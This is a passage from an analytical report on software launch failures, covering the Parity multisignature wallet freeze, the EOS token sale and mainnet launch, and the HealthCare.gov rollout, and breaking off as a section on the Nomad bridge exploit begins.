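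Their reasons for thinking it minor are partly a matter of inference. 3esmit began with "BTW" and mentioned neither the kill function nor any risk to money, so the comment reads like advice on tidiness. The developers also seem to have thought of the library as code rather than as something a person could own. OpenZeppelin, a company that builds tools for smart contracts, blamed the flaw on this failure to see that the library was a contract with its own records. The kill function looked safe because only an owner could run it, as mattcondon notes, and that restriction worked as designed. After the July theft, the developers may also have been looking for ways someone could steal ether, and a thief had nothing to gain from owning the library because it held none of the customers' ether.

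All this makes the mistake easy to understand, but the delay was still not a reasonable bet. Suppose the call would have cost $200 of an engineer's time. By November the wallets held about $150 million, so the call was worth making unless the chance of losing the money was below $200 ÷ $150 million, or 1 in 750,000. Even with a hundredth of that money at stake, the threshold would have been 1 in 7,500. Nobody who had learned of a critical flaw in the same function a few weeks earlier could have justified such confidence. Probably nobody at Parity estimated the chance at all, because once the developers had called the suggestion a convenience, they had no reason to ask what could go wrong.

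### The November freeze

At 14:33 UTC on 6 November, a user named devops199 called initWallet on the library and became its owner. At 15:25 devops199 ran the kill function, which deleted the library's code. The wallets kept forwarding requests to an address that no longer held any code, so they could still receive ether but could not send it. They also returned "true" when devops199 checked whether an arbitrary address was one of their owners, because a call to an address with no code does nothing but still counts as a success.

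At 15:54 devops199 opened a report on GitHub titled *anyone can kill your contract* and wrote, "I accidentally killed it." Parity published a warning almost four hours later. Kosta Popov, whose company Cappasity had about $1 million in a frozen wallet, concluded from devops199's other transactions that the act was deliberate. Even if Popov is right, devops199 needed no special skill or access and gained nothing from the act.

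Early estimates of the damage ranged from $150 million to $280 million (Fortune, 2017). The count that best fits the other evidence comes from Parity's post-mortem of 15 November, which listed 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, as well as other tokens. O'Leary (2017) found 584 wallets on a tracking website that Parity ran, and the victims later counted 598, but the victims' breakdown of the losses adds up to the same 513,774 ether. Hacking Distributed (2017) gives 514,774, which is exactly 1,000 higher and looks like a mistake. The lost ether was worth about $154 million at the time and $170 million at the price a week later.

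The largest share, 306,276 ether or about 60% of the total, came from the token sale for Polkadot, a planned blockchain. O'Leary valued it at $98 million and described Polkadot as Wood's project. The victims stress that Polkadot and Parity were separate organisations, and that the ether came from buyers of Polkadot's tokens. Iconomi, another token project, lost access to 114,939 ether.

Polkadot's loss is the best evidence that Parity's confidence was sincere. A founder who doubted the wallets would hardly have let his next project keep most of its money in one, even if his company might have called them secure to attract customers. The usual innocent reasons for postponing a fix don't apply either. The call would have cost almost nothing, and keeping quiet protected nobody, because the suggestion was already public.

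### Where Parity's expertise stopped

Parity promised an outside security audit and a team dedicated to operational security, and it stopped offering multisignature wallets for the time being. Three engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve person-weeks reviewing parts of its code in early 2018. Feist, Little and Ying (2018), in *Parity Security Assessment*, praised the code written in Rust, the language of Parity's client, as "of great quality" and written with security in mind. They were much less impressed by the smart contracts, which were written in Solidity and needed unit tests, better documentation and a consistent style. Several of the problems had arisen because developers copied code from one contract into another.

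Feist and colleagues reported 8 problems in the Rust and JavaScript code and 20 in the contracts. One of the 20 was reentrancy, about twenty months after an attacker used the same kind of flaw to drain The DAO. The counts can't be compared as error rates because the two bodies of code differed in size and the reviewers did not finish every part. Still, the same reviewers judged the company's work in both and reached opposite verdicts on its quality. The audit did not cover the multisignature wallet itself.

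Users who reasoned that Parity's wallets must be safe were relying on its record with a different kind of software. Over several years, Parity had shown that it could write a fast and reliable client, which it could update whenever someone found a bug. It had no comparable record of writing contracts that it could not change and that strangers could call in any order. The case shows that skill in one kind of programming was a poor guide to safety in a closely related kind, though it does not show that novices would have done as well.

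### Attempts to recover the money

The ether was still in the wallets, so a change to Ethereum's rules could in principle have returned it to its owners, as the 2016 hard fork had done for The DAO's investors.

In December 2017 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, published *Contract revival EIP specification drafts* (5chdn, 2017), which set out four ways to let someone put new code at the address of a deleted contract. An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a formal request to change Ethereum. Lefteris Karapetsas, The DAO's former lead engineer, objected that all four would change the meaning of every existing contract with a self-destruct function. Another commenter pointed out that under one version a stranger might be able to seize tokens that a deleted contract still held. Parity's plan to undo its mistake would have weakened a guarantee that other people's contracts relied on.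 3esmit, who had made the August suggestion, also opposed reviving contracts in general, but supported a one-off hard fork to restore the library.

Schoedon proposed just that in April 2018 with *EIP-999*, which would have restored the library with a corrected version that nobody could claim or kill. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer, told CoinDesk (*The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*) that the proposal was technically sounder and more honest than the earlier drafts, but that a large part of the community opposed it. Opponents feared that rescuing one group would oblige developers to judge every later request and would invite bribery. Joey Krug, a founder of the prediction market Augur, favoured such rescues "provided the code was actually audited", a condition Parity's library would not have met.

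After ether holders voted on the proposal, Parity said it had no intention of splitting the Ethereum chain, according to Brave New Coin. When Schoedon tried in July 2018 to have EIP-999 marked "accepted", opponents responded with a request to mark it "rejected" (Cryptonewz, 2018). *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* (Wieczner, 2019) described hopes that a general upgrade of Ethereum might free the money, but the upgrade did not.

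More than seven years after the freeze, victims were still asking for help, but no longer for a hard fork. The *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol*, which they wrote, proposed that owners of frozen ether permanently give up their claim to it in exchange for a token. Ethereum would gradually redeem these tokens with transaction fees that it now destroys. A council of fifteen experts would decide who qualified. One reader objected that this would bring personal judgement into a network that people expect to run on objective rules.

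## EOS, 2018: four billion dollars raised before the software ran

The buyers of EOS tokens paid for a blockchain that did not exist when the sale opened, whereas Parity's customers had entrusted their money to code that anyone could inspect. Block.one, the maker of EOS, promised a faster and cheaper platform than Ethereum and raised about $4.1 billion, a record for a token sale. The network went live in June 2018, almost two weeks late, and stopped for several hours within two days. Block.one's errors were milder than those at The DAO or Parity, but the buyers' judgement needs more explanation because they had less information and paid far more.

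### The sale and its small print

Block.one, founded in 2016 and registered in the Cayman Islands, sold 900 million tokens on Ethereum between 26 June 2017 and 1 June 2018 and kept another 100 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Block.one* (2019) describes the sale. Block.one sold the first 200 million tokens over five days and the rest in 350 auctions of 2 million tokens, each lasting 23 hours. Buyers split each auction's tokens in proportion to the ether they sent. If they sent 20,000 ether in total, each token cost 0.01 ether. A large last-minute order could therefore raise the price for everyone.

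The SEC found that Block.one had no product when the sale opened and that its software was "largely conceptual". Buyers paid about $4.40 per token on average, or $3.96 billion in total, close to the $4.1 billion reported in The Block's *Block.one agrees to pay $24M penalty for unregistered EOS ICO* (2019).

EOS had raised around $700 million by mid-December 2017, according to *Investors Are Lining Up to Buy This Cryptocurrency With 'No Purpose'* (Price, 2017). If that figure and the final $4 billion value the ether in the same way, more than 80% of the money arrived in the last five and a half months of the sale. Block.one began releasing test versions of the software that December, so most of the money came from people who could have tried it or paid someone else to.

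The "no purpose" in Price's title came from the contract that every buyer had to accept by ticking a box. Under Block.one's *EOS Token Purchase Agreement* (2017), buyers agreed that:

- the tokens had no "rights, uses, purpose, attributes, functionalities or features";
- Block.one would write the software but would not launch a public blockchain with it, and perhaps nobody would;
- if someone did launch one, buyers might receive nothing on it;
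- the software was "new and untested" and might never be finished;
- Block.one could spend the money as it liked and would give no refunds.

The contract described the tokens as useless, and it also required buyers to declare that they were not buying them for investment, speculation or quick resale.

Block.one's marketing was much more hopeful. According to the SEC, the company advertised on a large billboard in Times Square, encouraged buyers to rely on its founders' expertise, and announced in January 2018 that it would invest $1 billion of the proceeds in businesses that used its software. Block.one later settled with the regulator without admitting or denying these findings. The contract and the billboard are poor evidence of what the company believed, but its actions in the last week of the sale are more revealing.

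### A check that vanished

On 11 May 2018 Chen and Peng, two researchers at the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360, found a serious flaw in the program that runs on each computer, or node, in an EOS network. They describe it in *EOS Node Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2018).

Programmers deliver EOS contracts in WebAssembly, a compact format for programs, and each contract includes a table of its functions. The contract's author sets the table's size, up to 1,024 entries, and the position at which the node should start filling it. A node must therefore refuse any position outside the table, and Block.one's programmers had written a check to do so. But they wrote it as an "assert", which works only in the debug version used during development. In the release version, which real nodes would run, the check did nothing.

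If a contract with a ten-entry table asked to write to entry 5,000, the debug version would stop with an error. The release version would overwrite whatever the node kept at that place in its memory. Chen and Peng built an attack on this:

1. The attacker publishes a malicious contract.
2. A node that produces blocks reads the contract and writes outside the table.
3. The overwritten memory lets the contract read and change anything in the node's memory, and the attacker takes over the node.
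4. The attacker puts the contract into a new block, and every full node that reads the block falls in the same way.

The researchers carried out the takeover on a test machine. They inferred the last step from how nodes process blocks and did not try it on a live network. Qihoo's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said the flaw was worth $100 million (TechNode, 2018), but his company sells security products, so he had reason to choose a high figure.

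### "On schedule"

Chen and Peng finished their demonstration on 28 May and contacted Daniel Larimer, Block.one's chief technology officer. He told them that the company would not ship EOS without fixing the flaw, and asked them to share the details privately because outsiders were already running test networks. Block.one changed the code on 29 May and closed the issue. The researchers replied the same day that the fix was incomplete because a problem remained on 32-bit systems.

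Qihoo also went public with the flaws on 29 May, and said that Block.one had promised to delay the launch until it had removed them. On 30 May Block.one denied any delay, writing that its team "has already fixed most and is hard at work with the remaining ones" and that version 1 was "on schedule" (The Next Web (2018)). Both sides may have been describing the same conversation, since Larimer's promise not to ship without a fix would not have required a delay if the fix took a day.

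The statement may well have been accurate about the flaws Block.one knew of, but the software's readiness also depended on flaws nobody had reported yet, and Larimer evidently expected some. On 28 May he had asked the public on Twitter to help find critical bugs "before our 1.0 release", offering $10,000 for each. CryptoSlate's *Ethical Hacker Exposes Vulnerabilities in EOS Code* (2018) reproduces the tweet. A formal bug bounty opened on 31 May, one day after the company had said it was on schedule and two days before the planned launch.

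Guido Vranken, a Dutch researcher, then spent about a week on the code. He put his earnings at $120,000, or twelve flaws at the advertised rate, but said he had lost count. *This hacker made $120K in a week by finding bugs in EOS* (The Next Web, 2018) reported that HackerOne, the website that ran the bounty, showed $90,000 for nine flaws in early June. By mid-June the site showed $100,000 for ten.

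Even the lower count is a bad sign about the code, because flaws take longer to find when few remain, and Vranken was finding more than one a day. Others kept finding flaws after he had finished. Block.one had paid out $534,500 by mid-December (The Next Web (2018)), which means at least 54 flaws if no award exceeded $10,000. In January 2019 it closed another eight reports, five of which earned the $10,000 reserved for critical flaws (The Next Web (2019)).

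Vranken's $120,000 was about 0.003% of the money raised. At the average price, the sale brought in $8.8 million per 23-hour auction, or his whole reward about every 19 minutes. All the bounties up to mid-December came to 0.013% of the proceeds, roughly a fifth of the share that The DAO's investors would have spent on one security expert. The $10,000 that Block.one offered for a critical flaw was a ten-thousandth of the value Zhou put on his firm's discovery. Vranken said he was happy with the rate. Block.one must also have spent money on its own testing, so these ratios do not measure its whole effort. Still, the company could have afforded to offer a bounty many times larger, and many months earlier.

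### Who decided to launch

Even if Block.one had enough money, its schedule may have been an obstacle. It had set the timetable in June 2017, when the software was mostly an idea. Under the purchase agreement, the Ethereum tokens would freeze within 48 hours of the end of the sale, and holders would have no replacement until a new blockchain was running. Postponing only the software would have made buyers wait longer. Block.one had reserved the right to extend the sale for any reason, so it could have postponed both, but it would have had to admit that it was late.

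In other token sales, the pressure often ran the opposite way. Projects had their money before they delivered anything, and a launch brought them no further payment. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found in *Coin-Operated Capitalism* that eleven of the projects behind the fifty largest sales of 2017 had not produced even a demonstration version by January 2019. Block.one did at least deliver, and because it could repair its software after release, keeping to the date was less reckless than it would have been for an immutable contract.

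Block.one had always said that others would launch the network, and the job fell to the candidates for "block producer", the 21 elected operators who would run its main computers. They met by video every day and voted on whether to launch the next day. Block.one had said the software was on schedule, but the planned date of 2 June passed and the candidates did not vote to launch until 10 June. By then Block.one had fixed the flaws that Vranken had reported up to 6 June, so the delay made the network safer.

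Even then the tokens stayed locked until the holders of 15% of them had voted in an election for the producers, which took most of a week. To vote, holders had to use their private keys, the secret codes that control their tokens. The Next Web's *Researchers continue to find vulnerabilities in $9 billion cryptocurrency EOS* (2018) reported that many feared losing their money if they exposed the keys. They had good reason, because thieves had tricked buyers into giving up their keys in the last days of the sale.

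The network became active on 14 June and stopped at 09:56 UTC on 16 June. Within five minutes the producers were on an international conference call, according to the EOS Block Producer Community. An hour later they told the standby producers to shut down their nodes and back up their data. At 13:03 they identified the fault, and Block.one prepared a patch. The timeline in CryptoGlobe's *EOS Mainnet Comes to a Halt as Bug Freezes Transactions* (2018) attributes the halt to how the software handled "deferred transactions", which a contract schedules to run later. The producers were all running Block.one's software, so one fault could stop the whole network.

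Estimates of the stoppage's length range from four to five hours. The patch was numbered 1.0.5, which suggests it was the fifth correction to version 1.0 in about two weeks. Shome (2018) wrote in *Concerns Arise as EOS Network Freezes Within Two Days of Activation* that EOS had launched without any public test network. That seems wrong, given what Larimer told the Qihoo researchers, but any rehearsals that took place missed this fault.

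### Did the market read the code?

One sale can't show whether buyers usually checked what they were buying. Cohney and three colleagues looked at the question more broadly, using the fifty token sales that raised the most in 2017, including EOS. Those sales raised about $2.6 billion in total. Acting as a sophisticated but busy investor would, the researchers collected the promises in each project's white paper, website and sale terms, then read the token's code to see whether it enforced them.

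The researchers chose promises that should matter to anyone who hopes a token will keep its value. A project might limit the number of tokens, pledge to destroy ("burn") some of them, or lock up the founders' share for a time ("vesting") so that they could not sell immediately. The researchers also checked whether the makers could change the token's code later, and whether the makers had told buyers so.

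| Feature | Projects | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | 40 promised it | 29 had it in code |
| Burning of tokens | 19 promised it | 12 had it in code |
| Lock on founders' tokens | 36 promised it | 11 had it in code |
| Power to change the code | 12 had it | 4 disclosed it |

Of the 49 projects that Cohney and colleagues could score, 35 had at least one mismatch between what they said and what their code did. The most striking mismatches involved the founders' lock, which protects buyers from the people they are paying. Of the 36 projects that promised one, 25 did not enforce it in code, so buyers had to trust the founders' word.

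Buyers do not seem to have cared whether the code enforced a project's promises. Robert Bartlett, a law professor, used the researchers' data to compare the tokens' returns after the sales. Projects that promised a lock or a supply limit had higher returns than those that did not, but whether the code enforced the promise made no consistent difference. Only one of the five most popular English-language rating sites posted anything about code, and it gave little detail.

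The study's sample, the fifty largest sales, is not typical, and its prices come from a short, mostly falling market and closely followed Bitcoin's. The researchers concede that they may have missed protections written elsewhere. They checked whether code matched promises about money, not whether it could resist theft or whether the product worked. Some promises were hardly binding. For example, Cohney and colleagues quote EOS's claim that the software "may be configured" to limit yearly growth in supply to 5%, but the purchase agreement left whoever launched the network free to change the software.

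Cohney and colleagues summarise other research on what did attract buyers. Paul Momtaz found that the quality of a project's management team, as rated on the website ICObench, was a leading predictor of success. Critics accused ICObench of selling its ratings, so his result may partly reflect buyers following scores that projects could buy. Lauren Rhue found that internet buzz was associated with higher value, while ratings from different sites matched poorly with one another and with prices. The main evidence that code mattered is Rhue's finding that tokens with bugs listed on Etherscan, a site for inspecting Ethereum contracts, had lower market values.

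### Three reasons not to check

The simplest explanation is that buyers could not read code. Few people can, and some projects published only the compiled version, which takes even a specialist a long time to decipher. Reading the source would not always have helped either. The faulty line in EOS looked like a safety check, and only someone who knew how the release version differed would have known that it did nothing.

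Inability to read code cannot explain why people ignored warnings that needed no technical skill. The purchase agreement was in English, and some people did read it. *Shedding some light on the EOS Token Purchase Agreement*, a forum post from the time of the sale, describes many newcomers as "extremely confused" by the agreement. The press had repeated its oddest clause by December 2017, and the comedian John Oliver later called EOS "a software startup that doesn't plan to sell any software" on American television. The largest holders could also have hired experts. At the end of the sale, 100 of some 330,000 wallets held about 75% of the tokens, worth around $30 million per wallet at the average price. Exchanges often keep many customers' tokens in one wallet, so there may have been fewer rich buyers than these figures suggest.

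Buyers may have relied on one another's judgment. Larimer had already created two well-known blockchain projects, and Brave New Coin's *Lessons learnt and questions raised from the EOS mainnet launch* credits the sale's success to the accomplished team and the promise of a fast platform. Each day's purchases could then have served as further evidence in the project's favor for the next day's buyers. Economists call this an information cascade, and a 2018 paper by Jongsub Lee, Tao Li and Donghwa Shin applied the idea to token sales.

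A small model shows how a cascade misleads people who reason correctly. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each buyer privately gets a hint that is right 60% of the time. The first two buyers get good hints and buy. The third gets a bad hint but infers from the two purchases that the first two hints were good. Two good hints and one bad one make the project 60% likely to be good, so the third buys as well. So does everyone after that, whatever their own hint. A thousand purchases are then no more evidence than the first two, which make the project 69% likely to be good, but someone who mistook them all for independent opinions would be almost certain it was good.

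In practice, buyers also saw advertising and paid ratings, so a cascade could start from fewer than two honest hints. This explanation fits the studies of buzz and reputation, but it is hard to prove for EOS because buyers who had each decided independently would leave the same record of purchases.

The remaining possibility is that buyers meant to resell and did not care whether the software worked. Exchanges were trading EOS tokens by 1 July 2017, five days after the sale began and eleven months before the software was finished. A buyer could win an auction and sell the next day, so the state of the code would affect the profit only if it affected other buyers. Block.one seems to have foreseen this, since it made buyers disclaim "immediate resale" and "arbitrage". Reselling was also profitable. The day after the halt, the token had fallen by only 3.7%, to $10.31, more than twice the average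 sale price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Record-breaking ICO Block.One's blockchain stumbles days after launch*.

The small fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patient believer in EOS could also have ignored a stoppage of a few hours. The low turnout in the producers' election is also ambiguous, since it might show that few holders cared about the network or that many were afraid to use their keys. Cohney and colleagues thought the market was mostly a mixture of a bubble and illegal money, with some professional investors, and noted that professionals can profit from a bubble if they sell in time. They also suggested that people who had grown rich on Bitcoin and ether, the only currency EOS accepted, were gambling with their winnings.

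Resale is the best explanation of the EOS sale, because only resale explains why people paid for a token that its seller described as useless. It also depends on the cascade, since a reseller must find someone who will pay more. Someone who bought in order to sell a week later was betting on other buyers and may have had no opinion about the code. The $4.1 billion raised therefore greatly overstates how many people believed that Block.one's software would work, and a project's founders would be wrong to treat such a sum as evidence of confidence in their engineering.

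### A mild failure

Of the six cases, EOS did the least direct damage. The halt erased no confirmed transactions, and no large theft through the software occurred in the first weeks. Chen and Peng had reported the flaw they found before the network went live. A defender of Block.one could say that its process worked, if only at the last minute, because outsiders found the flaws, the company repaired them quickly and the operators waited.

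The thefts that did occur relied on deceiving buyers, not on flaws in the code. In the last week of the sale, an intruder got into Block.one's customer-support account and sent messages from the company's email domain. Other thieves copied the EOS website at an address that spelled "eos" with a tiny dot over the "o". Buyers who typed in their private keys lost their tokens. *Cryptocurrency Hackers Are Stealing from EOS's $4 Billion ICO* (Wieczner, 2018) estimated the total loss at $1 million or more. On 17 June, the day after the halt, the block producers froze seven accounts that they suspected thieves had taken over. Finance Magnates' *EOS BPs Freeze Seven Accounts Without Going Through Arbitration* (2018) reported that they were criticized for skipping the arbitration that the network's rules called for. The producers could stop the network, patch it and freeze accounts within a weekend,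 none of which The DAO's makers had been able to do, but this protection required users to trust 21 operators.

Block.one kept the buyers' money, which it had described from the beginning as company "revenue". In September 2019 the SEC ruled that the tokens were securities that Block.one should have registered before selling. Block.one paid a penalty of $24 million, about 0.6% of what it had raised. The penalty went to the US Treasury, and the order did not require the company to refund anyone.

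## HealthCare.gov, 2013: a launch date that outranked the tests

The US government built HealthCare.gov so that people could compare and buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and opened it on 1 October 2013. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. Like Block.one, the officials in charge had set their launch date long before anyone knew how hard the software would be to write.

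The evidence on this launch is unusually good. For a case study, the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG, 2016) interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the contracts in *Healthcare.gov* (2014) and the software in a second report with the same title (2015). Emails from before the launch are the most useful evidence, because everyone involved later had a reason to remember either giving a warning or never receiving one.

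### Sixty contracts and a moving target

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the government's largest health insurance programmes, managed the project. It awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace*. GAO, which also counted orders placed under existing contracts, found that CMS had committed $840 million under 62 contracts and orders by March 2014.

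CGI Federal had the largest job, the central system that decided who was eligible and enrolled them. CMS's commitment to this work rose from $56 million in September 2011 to $209 million by February 2014. The cost of the "data hub", which checked applicants' details against other agencies' records, rose from $30 million to $85 million. QSSI built the hub and also supplied the system people used to create accounts.

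CMS hired CGI Federal before it knew how many states would use the site, and then kept changing its instructions. CMS staff without authority over the contracts ordered extra work about 40 times, worth a total of over $30 million. The contract paid CGI Federal's costs plus a fixed fee, so CMS also paid for the hours the company spent correcting defects.

In 2010, a small government team built the first HealthCare.gov in three months for about $17 million. It ran smoothly, but it only displayed information about insurance plans. Staff told HHS OIG that the project's relative ease may have led them to underestimate the much harder site that followed.

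### Tests without a pass mark

CMS received plenty of evidence in 2013 that the software was not ready.

| Date in 2013 | What CMS learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Only about 65% of the central system would be ready by September | GAO |
| July | A simple early component for creating accounts had 105 defects a week after its due date | HHS OIG |
| September | Independent reviewers found 45 critical and 324 serious code errors, and no evidence that anyone was correcting them | GAO |
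| 24 September | CMS's chief information security officer had doubts about the central system, citing a lack of security testing | HHS OIG |
| 26 September | The site could carry far fewer simultaneous users than planned | HHS OIG |

CMS had planned to review the system's readiness at least six months before the launch, but it held only a partial review, in September, while developers were still writing and testing code. It never completed an end-to-end test, in which testers go through the whole process as a customer would, because parts of the system arrived too late. GAO also found that the test documents lacked key elements such as criteria for passing, so nobody had a clear reason to stop even if the results were terrible.

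After the load test of 26 September, CMS officials drove straight to Terremark, which supplied the computers, and asked it to double the site's capacity in 72 hours. Terremark rented planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers. By 30 September a CMS technical official had told the agency's head, Marilyn Tavenner, that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

The next day 250,000 people were on the site at once. The government's chief technology officer blamed the crowd, which was five times the roughly 50,000 that planners had allowed for. Traffic was part of the problem. The repaired site had about a fifth as many simultaneous users, 49,156, on the last day in December to sign up for January coverage. But the site was down about 60% of the time in some weeks of October, and government investigators attributed part of that to hundreds of software errors.

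Some of these errors multiplied the load. HHS OIG describes operations that should have made one or two database requests but made more than 100, each for a record about ten times the ideal size. Such an operation would move roughly 500 to 1,000 times as much data as necessary, so doubling the number of computers could not make up for it.

Other problems arose because the builders did not know enough about each other's work. Visitors had to create an account before they could see plans, and QSSI's account system became the bottleneck. QSSI said it had not known about this requirement because it expected a separate tool to let people browse without an account. CMS postponed that tool 11 days before the launch. CMS officials later explained that the tool would have required an account anyway, so QSSI had based its load estimate on a mistaken understanding of the design.

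### How the warnings travelled

Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed, documented warnings about the project, all formally sent to senior leaders or project managers. By January 2013, the most common advice was to put one person or office in charge and to stop changing the policy that the software had to implement.

Technical staff and senior officials received different warnings. TurningPoint, an outside firm, wrote 11 technical reports, and its April 2013 list of the ten greatest risks included inadequate planning for capacity. Only technical staff saw these. In early 2013 the health secretary hired the consultants McKinsey to review the project, but only senior officials saw their recommendations about its management. CMS's deputy chief information officer, the senior technician on the project, said the technical staff did not even know about McKinsey's findings. The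 officials who could have moved the launch date therefore lacked much of the evidence about the code.

In March 2013, CMS received a review that found the site did not meet key requirements for a successful rollout. When the trade journal AJMC reported on the review, the agency said it had taken appropriate steps. HHS OIG found that such steps were often half-hearted. For example, when CMS was urged to appoint a single leader, it gave the project to its chief operating officer, who already had a full job, and never formally announced the appointment. One staff member recalled that "the group sort of knew". When investigators later asked which division had led the project, staff named four different ones.

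In June 2013, when GAO pointed to possible difficulties, the health department replied that it was confident the insurance marketplaces would be open and functioning in every state on 1 October. Three months earlier, CMS had estimated in its own contract documents that about a third of the central system would not be ready.

Over the summer, staff reported fewer problems to executives. Emails show that many technical staff expected to succeed, saw little benefit in causing alarm, and were too busy to brief executives. The health department's technology leaders asked CMS for information and did not get it. A month before the launch, CMS's leaders asked to see the application working, and CGI Federal showed them pictures of it. The company later gave two successful live demonstrations, but these were weak evidence of readiness because, like unit tests, they followed paths the developers had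 chosen. They also didn't test the application with large numbers of simultaneous users.

### Who was overconfident?

The engineers were not overconfident about the code. One CMS technician wrote in an email, "We are in bad shape. Perhaps worse than ever." In August, staff discussed scrapping the software and starting again. CGI Federal had reported every week since February 2012 that late decisions were delaying its work, but its managers later regretted not going directly to Marilyn Tavenner, the CMS administrator.

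The engineers overestimated their ability to rescue the project. CGI Federal did not ask for more staff or more time that summer, and a CMS official wrote of people "thinking and hoping" that the next fix would be enough. One technical official described the launch itself as a test, after which CMS would fix whatever was wrong. Some at CMS were thinking of Medicare Part D, a drug insurance programme that had started badly and recovered quickly, but its system was smaller, and one recovery was weak evidence that CMS could do the same with HealthCare.gov.

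The senior officials can fairly claim that nobody gave them the full picture, but they knew about many of the problems. The top security official at CMS testified that its leaders were not properly briefed on the problems found in security testing. One former colleague later recalled meetings with leaders who did not know there was "an enormous fire burning behind them". Their actions at the time, however, show that they had heard a good deal. They postponed the Spanish-language site and the small-business site, more than doubled the technical staff in August, and had Tavenner personally authorise the system to operate because of the security concerns. They did not grasp how bad the problems were in combination, and CMS had never made anyone responsible for assessing them together.

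Even if the leaders understood the danger, the law did not stop them from delaying the launch. The Affordable Care Act required the marketplaces to be operating by 1 January 2014. The health department chose 1 October 2013 in its own regulations, proposed in July 2011 and made final in March 2012, though some staff and contractors wrongly believed that the date was in the law. There was real political pressure against a delay, because the White House had publicly promised 1 October and officials feared that missing it would help opponents in Congress repeal the Act.

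However, nobody found out how strong that pressure was. HHS OIG found no formal discussion of a delay between January and October 2013. CGI Federal did not request a delay because it assumed that CMS would refuse, and CMS technicians complained to one another that the schedule was unrealistic. CMS's leaders had less freedom to change dates than a private company, but they did not use all the freedom they had. In mid-2012, CMS had already postponed the launch from July to October 2013. After the launch failed, CMS gave people nine more days to sign up for January coverage, and it later moved the start of the 2015 enrolment period by a month.

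HealthCare.gov could have opened later and still met the legal deadline, since the site worked tolerably by 1 December and about 1.2 million people had chosen plans through it by 28 December. But a delay might not have saved the launch. The public failure brought in the engineers who repaired the site, and developers could not see the worst faults in the central system until they had cleared the bottleneck at its entrance. Without the crisis, CMS might have made no better use of two more months than it had of the previous ones.

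The fixed launch date explains the most, because it also made the other failures more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that a site is not ready, that a failed launch would do 10 units of harm, and that a delay would do 3. Launching without a test has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If managers run a reliable test first and delay only when the site fails it, the expected harm falls to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If they will launch whatever the result, the expected harm stays at 4, and the test is useful only for guiding last-minute repairs.

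Engineers in that position have little reason to press bad news on their superiors, and managers have little reason to look for it. A CMS communications official recalled of the final weeks, "It was never a matter of whether we moved forward." The remaining decision was how to prepare the public for problems.

CMS's leaders clearly expected some trouble, since the agency warned the public of possible problems and bought computers in a panic. But they almost certainly did not expect only six enrolments. Their error was to expect a bad first week without considering that the site might barely work.

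### Unready but not robbed

GAO found that HealthCare.gov had also opened with incomplete security tests and no alternative processing site to keep the service running through a major disruption. Tavenner's authorisation of 27 September was for six months, on condition that CMS completed the tests in that time.

Attackers probed CMS's systems, and in mid-2014 one broke into a test server. GAO reviewed CMS's records of security incidents connected with the site and found no evidence that an outside attacker had compromised sensitive data, though CMS may have missed a break-in. The review still shows that security weaknesses were not what stopped people from enrolling when the site launched on 1 October.

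### The repair

The repair was disorganized at first. The government had shut down for lack of funds on the morning of the launch, and for 16 days key offices worked with about a third of their staff. Each contractor monitored only its own system. A member of the repair team recalled that early on they often learned from CNN that the site was down.

On 22 October the health department put Jeffrey Zients, an experienced government manager, in charge of the repair. The White House had also recruited engineers from leading technology companies. HHS OIG describes several changes in how people worked:

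- CMS moved the work to one command centre, where managers assigned people by skill and not by employer.
- QSSI became the "systems integrator", responsible for coordinating all the contractors. Advisers had suggested such a role since 2011, but CMS had believed it was doing the job itself.
- The team installed tools that monitored the whole site.
- Engineers corrected the existing code instead of starting again, while other developers built replacements for three key parts in case the originals failed.
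- The board that approved changes to the software, which had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, met every day.

The department promised that the site would work smoothly for "the vast majority of users" by the end of November. This promise was more modest than the one it made in June and, according to press reports, was based on assurances from the engineers doing the repairs. The department again left CMS's managers at the command centre out of the decision and told them the date afterwards, but this time the team met it.

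| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the site was available | 42.9% in early November | Just over 93% by the end of November |
| Response time of the central system | 8 seconds in late October | Under 1 second by December |
| Error rate | 6% | Under 1% by the end of November |

GAO reported these figures from the health department and CMS. Availability of 93% still means about 1 hour 40 minutes of failure a day, which would be unacceptable for a bank or a large online shop. The team also built a queue that held visitors when the site was full, so some of the improvement came from limiting the load. By the end of the first enrolment period, on 31 March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen plans through the site.

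CMS prepared differently for the second enrolment period. In April 2014, seven months before it opened, managers cut about half of the planned features. From 7 October, they allowed only code changes that fixed problems found in testing. When a new account system was not ready in late summer, they adapted the old one and finished the new one after the enrolment rush. They also tried out a new application form on a small group of customers first. The site reopened on 15 November 2014 with capacity for 250,000 simultaneous users and had no CMS system outages during the enrolment period.

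The code was still poor in July 2014, when reviewers found more than 11,000 critical violations of coding standards in the enrolment module alone, according to GAO. That number can't be compared directly with the 45 critical errors of September 2013, because the reviewers may have counted different things. A count of defects would also have been a poor way to judge whether the site was ready. Despite the defects, the site served its users that autumn because CMS had left time for testing, dropped what it could not finish, and prepared alternatives for the parts most likely to fail.

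## The Nomad bridge, 2022: an audit finding the developers disputed

In June 2022 the developers of Nomad, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, changed their code in response to a security audit. On 1 August hundreds of transactions exploited the change and took about $190 million, nearly everything the service held. A comparison of the code with the audit finding that the developers disputed suggests that the finding was about a different problem, and that no outside auditor had read the code that failed. The finding looked like a warning about the flaw because it concerned empty values, and the thieves used an empty value to get in.

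### How a bridge works

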